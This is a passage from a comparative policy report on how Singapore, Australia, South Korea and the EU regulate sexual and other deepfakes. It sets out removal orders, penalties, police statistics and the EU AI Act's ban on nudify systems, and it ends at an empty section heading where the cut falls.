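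The best-known formal direction is the TikTok order that came one day after a complaint. It concerned a July 2026 post that linked a woman to the resignation of the politician Faishal Ibrahim. The OSC acted on a report and determined that online harmful activity had taken place, according to CNA's *Online Safety Commission acts against TikTok post linking woman to Faishal's resignation* (2026). The five-day average is a slightly different measure, of the time a platform took to respond to a user, but the gap is wide enough that the OSC was almost certainly faster in this case.

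The case was also prominent, and the post was about a politician's resignation. The woman had a strong claim to be left alone, but the public had an interest in why the politician resigned. That makes this a harder decision than an order to remove a nude image, and the Commissioner applied the same low threshold.

### The same image in Australia

If the colleague lived in Australia, she could complain to eSafety without contacting Instagram first. The Online Safety Act 2021 covers the image if either she or the man who posted it ordinarily lives in Australia.

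eSafety can give a removal notice to the service that carries the image, the company that hosts it or the person who posted it. The recipient has 24 hours to remove it, unless the Commissioner allows longer. Until the 2021 Act, the limit was 48 hours. The maximum civil penalty for ignoring a notice is 500 penalty units, which came to A$165,000 at the 2025 rate, and a company can face five times as much. The same maximum applies to posting the image in the first place. eSafety has to ask a court to impose these penalties, as it did in the Federal Court over images on the site MrDeepfakes.

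The Australian ban also covers threats to post an intimate image. Section 13 of Singapore's Act covers sharing, offering and advertising such an image, but not threatening to share it. A victim in Singapore would probably have to report the threat as harassment and wait 24 hours.

This difference matters because sextortion is common. eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about it between July and December 2025. Men and boys made up 85% of the victims, according to Rintoul's *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*. Blackmailers used to have to trick a victim into sending a nude picture, but a nudify app lets them make one from a profile photograph.

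Singapore's Commissioner has more powers against repeat offenders than Australia's regulator, including orders to hide identical copies of an image or restrict a poster's new accounts. Australia's image scheme has no equivalent orders, and each notice applies to a particular image.

### Requests instead of notices

eSafety rarely uses its formal powers over intimate images. eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026) records 22 removal notices from 2021–22 to December 2025, against 10,237 informal notifications to platforms. That is about one notice for every 465 notifications.

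Like the OSC's referrals, these notifications leave the decision to the platform. eSafety renamed them from "informal requests" to "complaint notifications" to make clear that they do not direct anyone to act, according to its *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026).

The method seems to work. In June 2025 eSafety reported a success rate of up to 98% in removing image-based abuse, and it was still citing that figure a year later. "Up to" suggests that the rate is lower in some periods or for some kinds of case. Platforms also know that a binding notice can follow, so voluntary cooperation might not be enough without the law.

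eSafety's published figures on deepfakes mainly concern children. In the 18 months to June 2025, it received twice as many reports of digitally altered intimate images of under-18s as in the previous seven years combined, and four in five targeted girls, according to China Daily (2025). The growth is clear, but a ratio without the underlying counts does not show whether schools face hundreds of cases or thousands. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, believes the real number is higher than the reports suggest.

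eSafety has since helped to introduce a reporting system in schools for cases in which teenage boys make sexual deepfakes of girls from public photographs, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

### Deepfakes that are not sexual

If the man had instead made a realistic video in which the colleague calmly confesses to stealing from her employer, the video could end her career, but neither regulator would have a clear power to remove it.

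According to Zachariah, victims in Singapore could still report only five harms on 15 October, all in force since 29 June 2026: harassment, doxxing, stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The government left inauthentic material abuse and online impersonation for later, and the Ministry of Law's *Am I a victim of online harm?* gives no date for them.

The fake confession fits the category of inauthentic material abuse almost perfectly. Until that section takes effect, the colleague would have to complain about the video under another category. Harassment fits poorly, because a calm confession is arguably neither abusive nor indecent.

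Doxxing may be her best chance. The bill defines it as publishing identity information in a way that a reasonable person would think was meant to cause harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. Identity information includes a person's name, photograph and employment details. If the post names her and her company, she could argue that the man published those details to humiliate her, and she would not have to wait 24 hours. This broad definition may be one reason doxxing is the most common complaint to the OSC.

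She could not sue for inauthentic material abuse either, because the new rights to sue cover the same five harms. She might instead go to court under the Protection from Harassment Act 2014, but she would need to know who posted the video or find another way to bring a claim.

In Australia she would have to rely on the adult abuse scheme, which requires the material to meet a serious harm test and to be menacing, harassing or offensive. She must first complain to the platform and give it 48 hours to act. The regulator, eSafety, says it received 13,585 valid complaints about adult cyber abuse from 2021–22 to December 2025 and found that 640 met the threshold, fewer than one in 20. In the second half of 2025, 71 of 2,461 did, fewer than one in 30. These numbers cover all kinds of adult cyber abuse, so the share could be higher or lower for deepfakes.

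eSafety acknowledged the gap in October 2026 in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, which The Queenslander quotes. A face swap, fake dance video or harmful meme may cause deep distress, but the regulator "may be unable to seek its removal" if it falls below the threshold.

Singapore's government could close its gap with a notification, since Parliament has already passed the definition. Australia would need to change its law. The Digital Duty of Care Bill, which the government introduced that month, focuses on how platforms assess and reduce risk. The Senate committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), also covers complaint and dispute processes. Better complaint handling might help the colleague, but it differs from a regulator's power to have one false video removed.

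### Acting without a complaint

Singapore's Commissioner cannot give a direction until someone has reported the harm, whereas Australia's eSafety can investigate a company without waiting for a victim. eSafety was already investigating X over child sexual exploitation material when reports emerged that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was generating such material, and it sought information from both companies, according to its *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026). It also took enforcement action against nudify services, and eight of the most widely used withdrew from Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards.

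Both Grok and X must have systems to detect and remove unlawful material, whether or not AI made it. According to Rintoul, companies that breach such duties can face penalties of up to A$54.6 million, far more than for ignoring a removal notice.

For the colleague's image, however, eSafety works more like the OSC than this suggests. Under the 2021 Act, a removal notice for an intimate image follows a complaint or an objection from the person shown. In practice, adult cyber abuse cases also start with complaints. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, eSafety sent 1,418 informal notifications about such cases. According to eSafety, members of the public prompted 1,338 of them, other government departments prompted 80, and its own staff prompted none.

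Australia's advantage is therefore that it acts against the tools and services. If a nudify app leaves the market, some people will never make an abusive image, and this doesn't require a victim to find one first.

### Speed, coverage and published figures

| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case over an intimate image | The victim, a parent or guardian, or someone the victim authorises | The person shown, or someone acting for them |
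| Waiting time before going to the regulator | None for intimate images, 24 hours for harassment | None for intimate images, 48 hours for other abuse of adults |
| Deadline for removal | Set in each direction; 6 to 48 hours after a victim's own notice to one of 12 services | 24 hours after a removal notice, unless extended |
| Maximum penalty for a company that ignores an order | S$500,000, plus S$50,000 a day after conviction | A$825,000 at the 2025 rate |
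| Threat to post a fake nude | Probably covered, as harassment | Covered |
| Non-sexual deepfake of an adult | Only if it fits another harm | Only if it meets the serious harm threshold |
| Reported success | More than 90% of referred reports resolved | Up to 98% in image-based abuse cases |

A complaint about a nude image on a large platform would probably have much the same result in either country, because both regulators first ask the company to remove it and most companies agree. Singapore's six-hour deadline is shorter than Australia's 24 hours, but only a court can enforce it. Australia's deadline starts only when eSafety issues a notice, which it hardly ever does. The success rates do not show how long victims are likely to wait.

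Australia has published more. The ACMA and eSafety annual report (2025) has an appendix on the complaint schemes, and eSafety has released yearly tables that separate formal notices from informal requests. The tables show that eSafety seldom gives an order, which people outside the agency could not otherwise know.

So far, the OSC's figures have come mainly from ministers and the press. Its first two months are too short for a full report, but the bill lets the Commissioner publish anonymised information about the reports received, the action taken and the outcome. The OSC could therefore publish the number of directions, the time each platform took to comply and the share of intimate images that were AI-generated.

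## Criminal law: prosecutions in South Korea and police orders in Singapore

The OSC and eSafety can get an image removed, but sending the person who made it to prison requires police and prosecutors to find that person. South Korean police caught 1,438 suspects over sexual deepfakes in the year to October 2025, most of them teenagers. Singapore's police also prosecute people, and under OCHA they can order a company to block users in Singapore from seeing suspected criminal material, even if they have not identified who posted it.

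### The Telegram rooms of 2024

In 2024 South Koreans learned of "acquaintance humiliation rooms" on Telegram, where members sent in photographs of women they knew and received pornographic deepfakes in return. Some rooms targeted a particular university, and others targeted schools or individual women and girls, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea*.

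The education ministry counted 617 victims of deepfake sex crimes in schools between January and 6 September 2024, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers, according to Baek and Park's *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (2025), a study for a provincial women's foundation.

The law at the time made it hard to prosecute people in these rooms. Prosecutors had to show that the maker created the image "for the purpose of dissemination", so a boy who made a fake nude of a classmate and kept it on his phone was hard to convict, and people who only watched were even harder to convict. Police solved 48% of cases involving fake sexual material in 2023, a much lower rate than for other online sexual offences, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024).

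### The amendments of October 2024

South Korea's amended statute on sexual crimes, promulgated on 16 October 2024, removed the need to prove intent to distribute. The maximum sentence for making or distributing a sexual deepfake rose from five years in prison to seven, according to ABC News, and the maximum fine is now 50 million won (about US$34,000). Buying, possessing, storing or viewing one became an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

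Late in the process, South Korean lawmakers added the word "knowingly" to the rule on possessing and viewing deepfake sexual material, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*. Without it, someone could have committed a crime by opening an unexplained file in a group chat.

The wider offence suits cases in which people order deepfakes for themselves. From 2023 to February 2026, a man in his twenties offered on social media to turn customers' photographs of their acquaintances into sexual videos. Police caught him and 112 customers, all men, according to Kim (2026) in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

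The deepfake article, Article 14-2, still does not cover one common form of abuse. Some people post a victim's ordinary photograph and personal details beside a sex video of somebody else, so that viewers take the victim for the person in the video. Baek and Park conclude that prosecutors cannot use the article in these cases because the photograph and video have not been combined into one fake image.

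Sentences have been far below the maximum. Of 87 people prosecuted over fake sexual videos in the four years after June 2020, 34 received suspended sentences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces Strengthened Joint Response Measures with Relevant Ministries*. The South Korean government promised in November 2024 to revise the sentencing guidelines.

Many suspects are also too young to face the maximum sentence. Police caught 573 people between January and November 2024, and 94 of them were aged 10 to 13 (The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*). South Korea does not convict children under 14, though a juvenile court can order supervision and similar measures.

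In July 2026, police in South Chungcheong province referred a high-school student to prosecutors for making and sharing deepfakes of three classmates. The school violence committee had reportedly ordered the student to change schools (The Asia Business Daily, *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*, 2026). That order probably made more difference to the three girls than any criminal sentence would.

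### Police in the rooms

Since September 2021, Korean police have been able to investigate online sexual crimes undercover, at first only when the victim was a child. Officers can conceal that they are police, or use forged documents to take on a false identity. Taking on a false identity requires a prosecutor's request and a court's approval. In November 2024 the National Assembly extended these powers to cases with adult victims, with 272 of the 273 members present voting in favour. The extension took effect on 4 June 2025.

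Police in Busan obtained such approval in December 2025 to enter a Telegram room where people shared fake sexual videos. The investigation led them to a serving officer at a Seoul police station, whom they suspected of making AI nudes of acquaintances and keeping about 5,600 illegal videos, including child abuse material. A court ordered the officer's detention in September 2026 (Chae, 2026, *'AI 성착취물 유포' 현직 경찰관 구속*).

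Police have quickly expanded their undercover work. They carried out 765 investigations in the first four years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Apprehend 93 in Three Months Through Undercover Investigations*. Between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, they carried out 879 and caught 877 people.

### Why the Korean numbers rose and then fell

The table combines police results from The Korea Times (2024), Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), The Korea Herald (2025) and Kim. "Teenagers" means people aged 10 to 19, so a few are legally adults.

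| Period | Deepfake cases | Suspects caught | Teenagers among suspects | Share of all online sex crimes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to 25 October 2024 | 964 reports | 506 | 81% | 69.5% (November 2023 to October 2024) |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 (1,827 with deepfake child abuse material) | 1,438 | 62% | 77.3% |
| 17 November 2025 to October 2026 | 1,168 | Not given | 59% | 74% |

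Most of the 2024 jump in deepfake cases recorded by South Korean police was probably a rise in reporting. Police received 156 reports in 2021 and 180 in 2023, then 964 in under ten months of 2024, more than half of them after police announced a crackdown in late August. Reports averaged 17.57 a day in the second week of September and 2.86 a day by late October. Deepfake production is unlikely to have risen and fallen that fast. The news more likely led people to look for deepfakes of themselves, and they found images made months earlier.

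The crime was already growing before then. The content regulator asked services to delete or block 1,913 sexual deepfakes in 2021 and 7,187 in 2023, nearly four times as many, while reports to the police rose by only 15%. The number of requests also depends on how hard the regulator's staff look, but the gap suggests that most victims did not know about the images or did not go to the police.

Police attributed the further rise in 2025 to easier AI tools and the wider law. They were also solving more cases, although the new offences may inflate that figure, because police usually discover a possession offence by searching the suspect's phone and so have already solved the case when they record it.

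Police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, down 26% from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. (The table's figure for 2026 is slightly lower although it covers a longer period, so the two counts must follow different rules, but both fell by about a quarter.) The count fell even though new undercover investigations more than tripled over the year, which would normally push it up. Police credit the heavier penalties and the government's wider response. Some of the drop may be real, and some may come from offenders moving to apps where neither victims nor police find the material.

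Police caught 411 teenagers in the 2024 period and 895 in the following year. Teenagers still made up a smaller share of those caught, since the number of adults rose faster, perhaps because the amended law also covers buyers and viewers.

Whether tougher law deters teenagers depends partly on what they already know. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects said they had not realised sexual deepfakes were a serious offence, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). But Baek and Park conclude from a 2024 education ministry survey that pupils understand both that they are a crime and how much they hurt victims. Suspects have a reason to plead ignorance, so the survey is the better guide to pupils in general. If it is right, lessons that only tell pupils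 deepfakes are illegal will achieve little. Baek and Park want schools to teach classmates who see such images how to help the victim.

### Deletion requests and Telegram

The content regulator, the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), handles the removal of images from the internet, which an arrest does not accomplish. It acts on its own monitoring, public complaints and police requests. It asks the service to delete the image, and if a foreign site does nothing, it asks Korean internet access providers to block it.

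The KCSC's requests over sexual deepfakes more than tripled in 2024, to 23,107. Police passed it 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds in the year to October 2025. Kim Byung-joon, who leads a KCSC team that tries to stop such material spreading, told the August 2026 forum that overseas sites rarely delete anything and that the commission has no practical way to make them.

Telegram changed more than most platforms. The KCSC had sent it deletion requests since 2019, and Telegram complied but did not confirm the deletions, so staff had to check each item by hand (Daum's *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request*). In early September 2024 the police opened their first investigation of the company, on suspicion of abetting the crimes. Woo Jong-soo, the head of the national investigation office, said Telegram did not readily provide account information to his officers or to investigators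 in other countries (The Korea Times, 2024).

That same week Telegram apologised and deleted 25 videos. Later in September it promised the KCSC that it would promptly remove illegal material on request, and agreed to a second hotline. It also began answering police requests. By June 2025 it had responded to more than 95% of those made since the previous October and had supplied over 1,000 sets of user data, including subscriber details and IP logs, according to Choi's *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (2025).

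In one early case, police used data from Telegram to catch a main operator of a group that had abused 234 victims. In another, they caught a high-school student and 23 others after an undercover operation and further help from Telegram.

Foreign services overall answered about 58% of the 26,697 data requests that Korean police sent them, so an app known for hiding its users now responds more often than average.

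French police had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, partly over the company's failure to curb crime on the app. His arrest probably explains the change better than anything South Korea did. Korean officials had been sending requests for five years, and they began getting regular answers within about two months of the arrest.

Some offenders have since moved to Signal, SimpleX and Viber, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025). Signal is a particular problem because even forensic examination recovers very little from it.

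### Australia's federal offence

Australia's federal offence dates from September 2024, a month before South Korea's amendments, but it is narrower because it covers only sending a sexual deepfake, not making, keeping or watching one. It is unclear how often prosecutors have used it. eSafety's case over images on MrDeepfakes was civil, so it could lead to a financial penalty but not prison.

### Singapore's two thresholds

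The powers to give orders under Singapore's OCHA took effect on 1 February 2024 and the codes for large services on 24 June 2024, according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023* (2023).

For most crimes, an officer must reasonably suspect that someone has committed an offence on the Act's list and that the online activity furthers it. The list includes offences involving terrorism, racial and religious harmony, drugs, violence and scams.

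The test is lower for scams and malicious cyber activity, such as phishing. The officer need only suspect, or have reason to believe, that the activity is preparation for such an offence, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Introduction to OCHA*. If someone sets up a page with a cloned video of a minister recommending an investment, police can act before anyone loses money.

Under OCHA, police can issue five kinds of orders, called directions. They can tell the poster to stop communicating the material, a service to hide it or to restrict an account, internet access providers to block a site, and an app store to stop offering an app. The effect of a direction is limited to Singapore. A service that disobeys can be prosecuted or have its own site blocked.

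In May 2026 a member of Singapore's Parliament asked about drug sales, scams and sexual crimes on Telegram, and the government replied that OCHA was its main tool against crime on communication platforms. The police could therefore presumably use it against chat rooms like the Korean ones.

### What the directions have removed

More than nine in ten items that services took down under OCHA were scam websites, advertisements, listings or accounts. Marc E, who directs the police's OCHA office, gave this figure in February 2026, and the police said services had acted on every direction, generally within 24 hours (Chua, 2026, *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*).

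He did not give a total, so the remainder could include anywhere from a handful to several thousand sexual or political deepfakes. Scams make up a high share partly because the threshold for them is lower and partly because scammers use large numbers of disposable pages. Full compliance is also easier to achieve when a platform has no wish to defend the material, such as a fake hotel room listing.

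Scam cases involving the five services subject to extra duties (those of Meta, Carousell, Telegram, WeChat and TikTok) fell by 36.5%, from 31,184 in 2024 to 19,787 in 2025. All other scam cases fell by about 14%. The difference is reasonable evidence that OCHA helped, although scammers' choices of platform may also have contributed.

### The directives to Meta

A direction deals with existing material. For services that the government has designated, police can also issue an implementation directive, which requires a company to build a system or change a process. Police can use these directives only against scams and malicious cyber activity.

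On 24 September 2025, Singapore police issued Meta with the first implementation directive under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Over the previous year or so, they had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts in which scammers used videos or images of senior politicians. Meta had six days to introduce stronger facial recognition in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there, or face a fine of up to S$1 million plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025).

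Scams using the listed politicians fell in number. Scammers then switched to people not on the list, according to the ministry's announcement of the second directive (2026). The directive, dated 27 January 2026, extended protection to other office-holders by the end of January and to people police consider at high risk by the end of February. The second group includes anyone who has told the police they were impersonated. Meta also had until 30 June to cover "notable Facebook users".

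Protection by list is limited because scammers can switch to another familiar face faster than police can write a new directive. Opening the list to anyone who files a police report was therefore a sensible change. It would help a doctor whose face appears in an advertisement for fake medicine, but not Renae Cheng, because her harasser is not running a scam.

### The codes of August 2026

In August 2026 the police issued three codes of practice, each of which applies continuously to all designated services of one type. One covers messaging and conferencing, one social media and one online shopping. The first two replace a single code from 2024, according to *New and Enhanced Codes of Practice Issued* (Lam and Peh, 2026). Companies have until 31 January 2027 to comply.

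In Singapore, social media services must verify advertisers, messaging apps must flag unknown contacts, and shopping sites must strengthen their logins (otp.sg, *Singapore tightens rules on social media advertisers and messaging platforms*, 2026). Advertiser checks are the most relevant to deepfakes, since a fake politician reaches far more people in a paid advertisement than in a post from a new account. The checks also make it harder to advertise anonymously, while ordinary users can still post without proving who they are.

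### AI-made material about the Indian community

In 2026 the authorities also used OCHA against material unrelated to scams. David Hoe, a member of Parliament, asked about content targeting Singapore's Indian community and AI-generated disinformation about the country on non-English platforms abroad. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, answered on 4 August that the authorities had issued directions to a number of platforms and that all had complied, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enforcement of online harms legislation's orders on non-English overseas platforms* (2026).

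Hoe had asked whether any directions went to the platforms where the material originated. Shanmugam said only that the directions went to platforms "used by many Singapore users" and restricted access to the material regardless of where it came from. The originals may therefore still be online elsewhere, and someone could repost them. Shanmugam did not name the platforms, describe the posts or say which offence the authorities suspected.

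This was a stronger response than in January, when the government issued no order over the AI videos about Lawrence Wong. The legal tests probably explain the difference. An order under OCHA requires a suspected crime. Stirring up hostility between racial groups is a crime in Singapore, but inventing a story about a prime minister's resignation may not be. POFMA covers such a story, but the minister has to explain why it is false. An OCHA order need not depend on whether a post is true, so police can deal with a stream of similar videos without refuting each one.

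### Catching people or cutting off material

The Korean approach is probably better than Singapore's when a pupil shares a fake nude of a classmate in a Telegram room. Korean police can join the room, ask Telegram for the pupil's details and seize the pupil's phone, which may contain images of other girls who do not yet know the images exist. In Singapore, a direction under OCHA would hide the room from users there within about a day, but the pupil would still have the files, and police would need an ordinary criminal investigation to get them.

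Using Korean-style arrests against a gang abroad that runs fake investment advertisements would take months and need another country's help, while Singapore can have the advertisements hidden within a day. But the gang remains free to try again, as the scammers did when they switched to people outside Meta's first list.

South Korea has tried to go after both the people who run illegal sites and the sites themselves. In the year to October 2026, police caught 38 suspected operators, held 16 in custody and froze about 3.35 billion won (US$2.2 million) in proceeds. For more than 70 sites, they destroyed the original videos or got the site shut down with help from other countries. This is slow, but it removes the source of the copies, which blocking a site in one country cannot do.

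## EU duties on platforms and rules for AI image tools

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mostly with procedure, whereas a police direction in Singapore hides one page and an arrest in South Korea stops one offender. The DSA governs how a service receives complaints, explains its decisions and, if it is very large, studies the harm it may cause. Other laws determine whether a particular deepfake is illegal, and the service usually makes the first decision about a post. In 2026 the EU added rules for image-generating software after X users had used Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to digitally undress people in photographs.

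### Orders, notices and trusted flaggers

Suppose the woman whose colleague nudified her holiday photograph lives in Germany. She can ask a court to order the platform to remove the image. The court's power to do this must come from German law or other EU law, because Article 9 of the DSA governs only the form of the order. The court must cite a legal basis, explain why the image is illegal and identify it, normally by its web address. The platform must then tell the court without undue delay what it has done.

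A victim's protection depends partly on where she lives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, Germany lacks a legal framework that deals adequately with gender-based violence online. She could still rely on data protection law or her right to her own image, but she would probably need a lawyer to work out how.

Under Article 16 of the DSA, every hosting service must let people report illegal content electronically. The sender must explain why the material is illegal and where it is, and must give a name and email address unless the notice concerns child sexual abuse. The service must decide in a timely and careful way, but the DSA sets no deadline in hours, unlike Singapore's rules on victims' notices.

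Platforms take these notices seriously because ignoring them can lead to liability. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it counts as knowing once it receives a notice from which a diligent moderator could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. If it then leaves the material up, it can lose that protection. The illegality is easy to see when a notice reports a realistic nude and states that the woman never consented, but not when it reports a convincing satirical video of a mayor, whose legality depends on national law about satire and reputation. A cautious company may remove the video anyway. The DSA tries to limit such removals by requiring hosts to give posters their reasons, and larger platforms must also handle appeals.

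Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise and independence. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of digital violence, is one. The platform still decides whether to act, so a trusted flagger's notice is closer to an informal notification from eSafety than to a Singapore direction.

### Risk assessment by the largest platforms

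Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess each year the risks they pose, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and victims of gender-based violence. They must also do an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 lists examples of measures they can take in response, including marking realistic deepfakes prominently and letting users flag them.

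These duties cover a platform's systems, so a single deepfake on the platform is weak evidence of a breach. The Commission has to show that the company overlooked a risk or responded to it badly, which requires internal documents and a lot of time.

Article 8 bars authorities in EU countries from imposing a general duty on a service to monitor what its users post or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A regulator therefore cannot make a platform scan every upload for deepfakes. A national court may still order a host to remove identical copies and close variants of an illegal post, as the EU's highest court accepted in 2019 in a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook. The same court's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 complicated the limit on monitoring by using data protection law to make an advertising site check some anonymous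 advertisements before publication.

### What a small message board must do

A message board counts as a small enterprise under the DSA if it has fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Most independent boards are far below both limits.

| Duty | Small message board | Larger platform | Platform with 45 million or more EU users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report back on official orders (Article 9) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
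| Publish a contact point and clear terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept and decide notices (Article 16) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give posters reasons for a removal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle appeals and use outside dispute bodies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give trusted flaggers priority (Article 22) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish regular transparency reports | No | Yes | Yes |
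| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor all posts | No | No | No |

The Digital Services Act's (DSA) exemptions for small platforms are sensible for a gardening forum with three volunteer moderators, but they also cover a board of the same size whose members trade nude deepfakes. That board must accept notices of illegal content like any other host, but nobody can require it to assess whether its design attracts abusers. A hobby board that earns nothing may fall outside the DSA altogether, because the act covers services normally provided for payment.

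### Investigations and fines to December 2026

The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. Regulators found that X's blue checkmarks were deceptively designed and could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine did not concern AI-generated images.

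In July 2026 the EU accepted measures that X had proposed to end the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X still wants the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. The case will show how well the EU can enforce the DSA against a large platform backed by its home government. Singapore would find such pressure much harder to withstand.

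In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult for people to report illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. In March 2024 it had asked eight large services about the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes. Its main case on synthetic media is the investigation of Grok, which it opened in January 2026 and had not finished by early December.

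### The duty to mark and the duty to label

The AI Act regulates the makers and professional users of AI systems. Article 50 puts one duty on each group, but news reports often confuse the two duties.

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. They must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect where the material came from. The marks may be invisible to viewers. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that they be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

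Deployers, who use an AI system professionally, must use a visible label to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Clearly artistic or satirical works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil them.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same law postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 or later. The 2 December deadline covered only the machine-readable marks, as visible labels for deepfakes were already compulsory. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits this distinction and describes 2 December as the day from which AI-generated content must carry a label.

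The Commission has published free, optional icons for the visible label, one for fully generated material and one for human work that AI has altered. A company that fails to mark or label faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The definition of a deployer is the weak point because it excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Under Article 50, an advertising agency must label a fake video it makes of a footballer, but a teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate at home has no duty to label it.

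### The ban on nudify systems

The amending law also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Its text is more conditional than the "outright ban on AI nudification apps" described by Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who steered the law through, in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the EU ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The consent must be for that particular image, so a woman who posts a beach photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, notes that the ban also applies to audio, so a sexual recording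 in a person's cloned voice can fall under it. A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for making such images, as a nudify app is. It also breaks the ban if its general image tool produces them foreseeably and repeatedly, without significant technical modification, because the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second rule matters more for large companies, because a provider cannot avoid the ban by marketing the product as a photo editor.

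The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably make the images less likely, but they need not be perfect. A tool meant to make intimate images of real people can stay on the market only if it can collect and demonstrate their consent.

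The ban fills part of the gap in the EU directive on violence against women because it covers nudes that show no sexual activity. But the preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae, and excludes partially nude pictures that show none of these. The ban may therefore allow a tool that puts women in bikinis without their permission.

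The ban also covers fewer users than it appears to. Its text refers to "the deployer", and a man who nudifies a colleague's photograph for his own amusement is probably not one, although Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. His case would fall to criminal law. The ban would apply to him if he sold the pictures or ran a paid service.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudify firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might earn back in a month. An order to leave the market or the loss of its app store listing would do it more harm.

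The Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers of AI built into a very large platform. National authorities supervise most stand-alone nudify services. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes a national communications regulator that did not yet know, in mid-2026, how the work would be divided. If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

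The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a complaint tool and draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how people find nudify apps through their services. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can govern an AI tool inside a platform it covers, but not a separate nudify app. Pairing the ban with these questions is therefore clever.

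NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, a site under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. A first-day check cannot show how well the ban is enforced, but it suggests that the operators were not worried enough to leave in advance, although they had known the date since July.

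### South Korea's labels and Australia's standards

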